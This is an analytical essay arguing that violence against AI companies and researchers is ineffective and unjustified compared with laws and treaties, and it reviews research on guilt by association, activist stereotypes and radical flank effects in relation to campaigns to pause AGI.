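The title states his conclusion, and there are good practical reasons to accept it. The critics' argument assumes that attacking the companies would prevent extinction, though they usually leave this premise out. If Altman had died, OpenAI's board would have appointed a successor and its engineers would have gone back to work. If the whole company had collapsed, its rivals would have hired the engineers. A law, however, can bind every company in a country at once, and a treaty can bind several countries. Restraint also depends on rivals trusting each other, as in Grace's games, and firebombs don't increase that trust.

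Yudkowsky's old argument against a ban on AI was that a single breach would defeat it. That argument is debatable, but it works very well against assassination, because the more firmly someone believes that any one of many developers could cause the disaster, the less he can expect to achieve by attacking one of them.

Violent attacks would probably cause almost no delay in AGI research, even if they were meant to frighten the whole industry. The computer industry boomed throughout Kaczynski's bombing campaign, and the Luddites' raids ended in defeat. A defender of violence might answer that even a short delay is valuable, as Grace argued about slowdowns in general. But an attack would probably also make it harder to pass the laws that could stop every developer, because politicians don't like to appear to give in to threats. Nobody has measured this damage to lawful campaigns.

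This reply depends on facts about the AI industry, and someone might reasonably want one that would hold even if those facts were different. Suppose one laboratory were so far ahead of the others that destroying it would delay AGI by ten years. The case against private violence would then rest on who is entitled to decide. The median AI researcher in the surveys Grace cited thought extinction unlikely, and many sensible people put the risk lower still. A man who kills because of his own estimate of the risk is deciding for everyone else, and opponents of AGI make much the same complaint about the companies. Nor could anyone limit permission for such violence to people worried about AI, since others are just as certain that abortion is mass murder or that a vaccine is poison.

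Laws rest on force too, as O'Rourke said, but they state in advance what is forbidden. A company that obeyed a limit on training would have nothing to fear from the police. It could challenge the limit in court or lobby to repeal it, and voters could remove the government that passed it. The victim of a private attacker has none of these protections.

Yudkowsky's earlier writing makes the distinction harder to maintain. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics who quote only the airstrike leave out that he was describing how states should enforce an agreement, not calling on readers to carry out bombings.

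But the data centre in his example belongs to a country outside the agreement. That country never consented to the limit, its courts don't recognise it and its citizens can't vote to change it, so bombing the data centre would look more like war than police work. He also wrote that governments should be less afraid of a shooting war than of a violation of the moratorium. States can sometimes justify a war to prevent a greater disaster, and a public ultimatum from a coalition of governments is very different from a man with a grudge and a list of targets. Even so, the simple distinction between law, which is predictable and avoidable, and private violence, which isn't, fits a domestic licence much better than it fits an airstrike on a foreign country.

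The critics' argument is poorly reasoned, and it also makes a poor prediction. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. To defend the argument, the critics would have to say that nearly all of the signatories are insincere. It's more likely that most people who fear extinction also think murder is wrong and wouldn't help.

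### What extremism researchers reported

Studies of anti-technology violence give some support to people who worry about rhetoric. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology in November 2026, Jordyn Abrams quotes research that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence among U.S. adults". She argues that social media can lead people from such fears towards extremist groups or violence.

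This association doesn't show that fear of technology causes support for violence. People who distrust every institution might be more likely to report both. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction, since it could include worries about surveillance or losing a job. And many people who tell a survey that violence is sometimes justified will never commit any. Abrams herself attributes the spread of hostility toward AI to "legitimate grievances" about what technology has done to society.

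Abrams distinguishes extremists whose sole aim is to destroy one technology, or all industrial technology, from those who add hostility to technology to some other cause. According to prosecutors, the student in Rome wanted to destroy the entire system. Moreno-Gama seems to have been concerned only with AI. Italian anarchists mostly belong to the second group. Birolini (2026), in *Così la minaccia anarchica sta rialzando la testa*, reported in October that Italy's intelligence services expect anarchists to attack AI infrastructure, because anarchists see AI as a new means of capitalist exploitation and a tool of war. Anarchists would still have these objections if superintelligence were proved safe.

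Abrams calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. The label fits the tradition she describes, in which people see technology as a single "mega-machine" and want to dismantle all of it. It's less helpful for understanding someone who fears only AGI. The police have good reason to study everyone who might attack a data centre as one group, whatever their motives. But someone who reads about extinction fears and the Unabomber in the same article may think they belong to the same movement, although GNET's own distinctions give reasons to separate them.

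### Calls for restraint from people who favour technology

Leaders of the AI industry still called for restraint after the attacks. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, posted "Dario is right".

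Prosecutors say that a man who feared AI tried to kill Altman five months before Altman endorsed a slower pace. Altman had more reason than most people to associate slowing AI with violence, so his endorsement is some evidence that the association isn't strong enough to prevent support for restriction, at least among people whom nobody would mistake for Luddites. It's weaker evidence about everyone else, because a chief executive is protected from that mistake, as Joy was by his reputation in 2000, and a student who posts on a campaign's forum has much less protection.

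Pacing is also milder than what PauseAI wants. An outside evaluator may find that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop the company from training it. Leading companies might profit from an agreement that kept newer rivals behind them. The executives may be sincere, but their promises require them to give up far less than a halt would.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that condemned the attack on Altman. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he sounds enthusiastic about technology but argues that society should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program may predict the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but it lacks generality and autonomy, so nobody needs to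 ban it.

He calls the alternative "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that stay under human control, and thinks they could deliver most of what people hope for from AGI in medicine, science and education. To keep developers away from the dangerous combination, he proposes that governments track large-scale computing power and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a model. His suggested limit for training is about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the upper limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Developers of the riskiest systems would also face strict legal liability, and safety rules would tighten as systems became more capable.

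Aguirre's case contradicts Kaczynski's claim that people can't keep the good parts of technology without the bad. It also avoids McKibben's claims about ageing and the true self, which transhumanists could never accept. Someone who wants new medicines can support Aguirre's plan and expect to get many of them. His plan gives people who love technology something to build, so it addresses the pain Grace described among them better than her example of radioactive toothpaste did.

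The weak point is autonomy, because a company that has a general and highly capable tool may need only a little extra software to make it act on its own. Customers will pay for a system that works without supervision because supervision is expensive. A cap on computing power helps, but better algorithms would weaken it, as they would weaken the 2025 treaty. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to deter companies from making such a tool autonomous. They would work on a company that expected to be sued and had something to lose, but less well on a government that wanted the system for its army.

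## What research shows about arguments associated with extremists

A reader can judge Aguirre's plan without asking who else wants to stop AGI. The same is true in principle of Kaczynski's passage on machines, though many people find that harder. Treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false is called the genetic fallacy. A related fallacy, guilt by association, is rejecting a claim because disreputable people also accept it.

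Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. Kaczynski published proofs in mathematical journals in the 1960s, and his arrest in 1996 didn't make any of them wrong, because anyone who doubted a theorem could still check the steps. Similarly, Joy's standing as a technologist won him readers, but it couldn't make a weak step in his case for relinquishment sound.

### When the source is evidence

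A source's character does matter when the reader has to take the source's word for something. Suppose Kaczynski had written that he visited a secret laboratory and saw a machine giving orders to its builders. The argument would then depend on his honesty, and he would be a poor witness because he pretended in his letters to be a group called FC.

The passage on machines contains no testimony of this kind. Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that computer scientists succeed in developing intelligent machines, then argues about what people would do next. The argument's weak points are that dependence isn't the same as control and that he describes only one way for people to stay in charge. These would be weak points no matter who had written the passage.

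Kaczynski comes closest to testimony when he says that a tiny elite would control the large systems "just as it is today". He offers no evidence for this in the passage, so a reader who accepts it is partly trusting his judgement of American society. Readers can reasonably trust that judgement less after learning how much he hated the scientific and bureaucratic establishment. But the sensible response is to look for better evidence about who controls large systems, which doesn't require any opinion of him.

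Readers can also use a writer's record to decide what to read, since nobody can check every argument and most manifestos by murderers are probably not worth the time. This reason for considering the record no longer applies once someone has read the argument and thought about it. Joy informally tested the passage on friends, who read it before they learned who wrote it, so the name should have changed their opinion very little.

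An association can also be evidence of danger, if holding a view reliably leads people to do harm. To show this, a critic needs to compare the rate of violence among people who hold the view with the rate among similar people who don't, because one violent believer doesn't establish a pattern. Many people read the machine passage in Kurzweil's book or Joy's article. Joy responded by proposing inspections and an oath for scientists, and Kurzweil went on promoting the technology.

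Even a good comparison would show only that the view was dangerous to spread, not that it was false. An accurate recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because it is accurate. Harmful results count more directly against a recommendation, since a recommendation is about what to do. Kaczynski's killings are therefore relevant to his call for revolution, which he began to act on himself, but much less relevant to the machine passage, which recommends nothing.

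### The Heartland billboard

The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, used an almost pure form of guilt by association. On 4 May 2012 it put up a digital billboard beside the Eisenhower Expressway outside Chicago. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*, the billboard showed Kaczynski's mug shot, the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" and Heartland's web address. Mother Jones' *Heartland* (2012) reported that the institute also planned billboards of Fidel Castro and the murderer Charles Manson.

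Heartland's website said it had chosen these men because they had publicly called global warming a crisis that required drastic action, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *Bin Laden, Unabomber, Manson Are Climate Change Believers So You’re Evil*. Heartland's announcement said that people who still believed in man-made global warming were "mostly on the radical fringe of society", as quoted in DeSmog's *Will Heartland Institute's Corporate Funders Tacitly Endorse Comparing Climate Realists* (2012), an article hostile to Heartland.

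Kaczynski's belief in global warming was not evidence against it. Nobody had accepted global warming on his word, so his character was irrelevant to whether it was happening. Tens of millions of Americans believed in it, and any group that large includes some murderers, as does the group of people who don't believe in it.

Heartland took the billboard down within about 24 hours, after its own supporters and others condemned it, according to Mongabay's *Fallout for Heartland Institute* (2012). James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, complained of "unsavoury tactics that only serve to distract from our message". *Lumping global warming believers in with the Unabomber proves catastrophic*, in Maclean's, reports that several companies withdrew their funding and that experts asked Heartland to stop listing them. The insurers State Farm and USAA were among the companies that left, according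 to a Los Angeles Times report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012). Joseph Bast, Heartland's president, said in a statement quoted in The Week's *Heartland's ballsy attack on climate-change theory* that he had meant the billboard to be "deliberately provocative".

Organizations that compare their opponents to the Unabomber can evidently lose money and supporters, as Heartland did, but those losses don't show whether the comparison persuaded anyone. The institute called its billboard an "experiment", but nobody seems to have surveyed the drivers who saw it. An insurer might withdraw its support because its customers were angry, regardless of how the billboard affected people who were undecided about climate change.

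Global warming was also a difficult target because scientists, politicians and many of State Farm's policyholders believed in it, and the billboard insulted all of them. People who wanted to halt AI research in 2012 were few and had no large companies on their side, so comparing them to Kaczynski would have been far less risky. A subtler comparison is also safer. Kurzweil put Kaczynski's position next to the abandonment of whole fields on a scale that readers could easily take as a neutral classification.

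### Stereotypes of activists

In *The ironic impact of activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) tested whether people avoid a cause because they dislike the sort of person who campaigns for it. Their North American participants tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant.

The University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) describes three of the experiments. In one, 62 undergraduates read a profile of a student who was a "typical" feminist, an "atypical" one, or someone whose views on feminism were not mentioned, then rated how well the stereotype fitted her and whether they would want to be associated with her. Another 89 undergraduates read a similar profile of a journalist and an article on women's rights that she had supposedly written, then rated 22 statements about what they planned to do for the cause. Students who thought a typical feminist had written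 the article planned to do less.

*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) contrasts a typical feminist, who goes to rallies, with an atypical one, who raises money by holding social events.

The team then recruited 140 Americans online and gave them an article about living sustainably. A third read that its writer was a stereotypical environmentalist, a third read that he was a less abrasive one, and a third read nothing about activism. The stereotypical environmentalist again inspired people least. Statistical analysis suggested this was partly because readers saw him as militant and eccentric, and partly because they didn't want to be associated with him.

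This is probably the closest experimental evidence that an argument is less persuasive when it is associated with people the audience dislikes, because participants read the same article and responded less when they disliked the kind of person who wrote it. The size of the effect is less certain. Neither the university nor Jarrett gives a figure, and the later experiments had only about 30 to 47 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect only fairly large differences. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate its size.

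The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Bashir and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, and their stereotypical activists went to rallies but hadn't killed anyone. The activists in the experiments also made the argument themselves, whereas someone who called for a pause on AGI in 2005 was not Kaczynski, so a reader would have had to connect the two before the association could do any harm. Joy resembled the atypical activist in these experiments, which may be one reason so many readers were willing to listen to him.

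### Radical flanks

An extreme wing might also help moderates by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call a movement's extreme wing its radical flank, and the wing's influence on support for the moderates, good or bad, the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this effect.

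The first experiment had 1,116 American participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. The group aimed either to improve factory farms or to end all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully, or they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of another group, which was peaceful.

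People who had read about radical tactics supported the peaceful group slightly more than the others did (5.25 versus 5.01 on a seven-point scale). The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. In the radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the peaceful group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who read this version and 69.3 among those who read about peaceful marches.

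In both experiments, the gain in support for the peaceful group is small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each half of the experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the peaceful group more strongly roughly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The radicals lost far more support than the peaceful group gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation.

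The effect came from radical tactics. A radical aim made no significant difference to support for the peaceful group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues think the violence made the peaceful group look less extreme by comparison, so people identified with it more. They found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

They also give reasons for caution. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to notice. With more time in between, people might blur them together. Opponents could also persuade the public that the groups were the same, which might remove the benefit or reverse it. Heartland tried something similar with its billboard, although it lumped a bomber together with everyone who accepted climate science.

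Two of the same researchers had earlier worked on experiments with a less encouraging result. In six studies of animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump protests, extreme protest reduced people's identification with the causes, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both findings can be right. People may think worse of a movement when they see only its extremists, and slightly better of a peaceful group when they see it as clearly separate from the extremists. If so, PauseAI was wise to disavow the attack on Altman's home quickly.

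### Replications and AI campaigns

Later experiments on radical flanks have had conflicting results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two of them, one with 485 people about a protest over university catering and one with 455 people about fracking. A violent flank raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment, but in the fracking experiment its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

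Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in the original. Kane posted the work himself, and his sample was just big enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The result is good evidence against an effect of that size, but it is compatible with effects from about −0.3 to nearly 0.4, so it doesn't contradict the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,600 people.

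Research on climate protest somewhat supports the idea that people blame the activists rather than their cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change than moderate ones did, even though people thought less of the protesters. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* likewise describes weak effects on British opinion, measured after people read a single article.

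These findings depend on how people hear about the activists. *Do Words Matter* (2026) points out that Simpson and colleagues described their radicals neutrally, while news coverage is often hostile. Coverage of Kaczynski was extremely hostile, and his crimes were far worse than anything the activists in these experiments did.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether violence against AI companies changes support for a pause. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what AI campaigners could learn from European protests against genetically modified crops, said there was no significant research on whether AI protests worked. The question became more pressing after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes campaigners disagreeing about whether to seek broad public support or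 keep working behind the scenes, as most had until then.

Consultants have tested messages about AI, though not messages linked to extremists. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and dehumanisation, then discussing AI systems that escape their developers' control, and only then catastrophe.

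Focus groups are a weak guide to the whole public, and a consultancy has an interest in finding a message that works. Still, neo-Luddites and McKibben raised several of the recommended opening themes long ago. If Engagious is right, ordinary Americans don't mind hearing them, and the discomfort Grace described may have been mostly limited to people who loved technology.

### From the public to the researchers

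The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, most of whom had probably thought little about the arguments before. The researchers who feared AI had read Joy, Kurzweil and often Kaczynski's passage, and had argued about relinquishment for years. They had less need to judge the arguments by a writer's reputation, so the association with Kaczynski should have changed their beliefs less than it would change those of someone new to the subject.

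The association with extremists may have affected what researchers were willing to say in public more than what they believed. Participants in Bashir and colleagues' experiments wanted to avoid the person making an argument even though they had read the argument itself. They risked nothing by answering a questionnaire, whereas a researcher who called for a halt might lose donors, colleagues or a job at a company he was criticising.

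The possible benefit of a radical flank is even harder to apply here. Simpson and colleagues' participants could compare violent activists with an organised, peaceful group that most of them already liked. In 2005 there was no well-known campaign to pause AI to compare with Kaczynski. Even if there had been, a transhumanist would probably not have identified with it just because it was peaceful, since he hoped to benefit from the research it would have tried to stop.

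Running the same experiment on the researchers themselves could not have settled this. The people writing seriously about AI risk in 2005 probably numbered in the dozens, too few to detect an effect as small as 0.14.

A researcher deciding whether to speak would have acted on the reaction he expected, which may have been quite different from the one he would have received. Psychologists could look for this mistake today by privately asking AI researchers whether they support restricting AGI research and how many of their colleagues they think do. If most guessed too low, some of the silence would be due to a mistake that publishing the results could correct.
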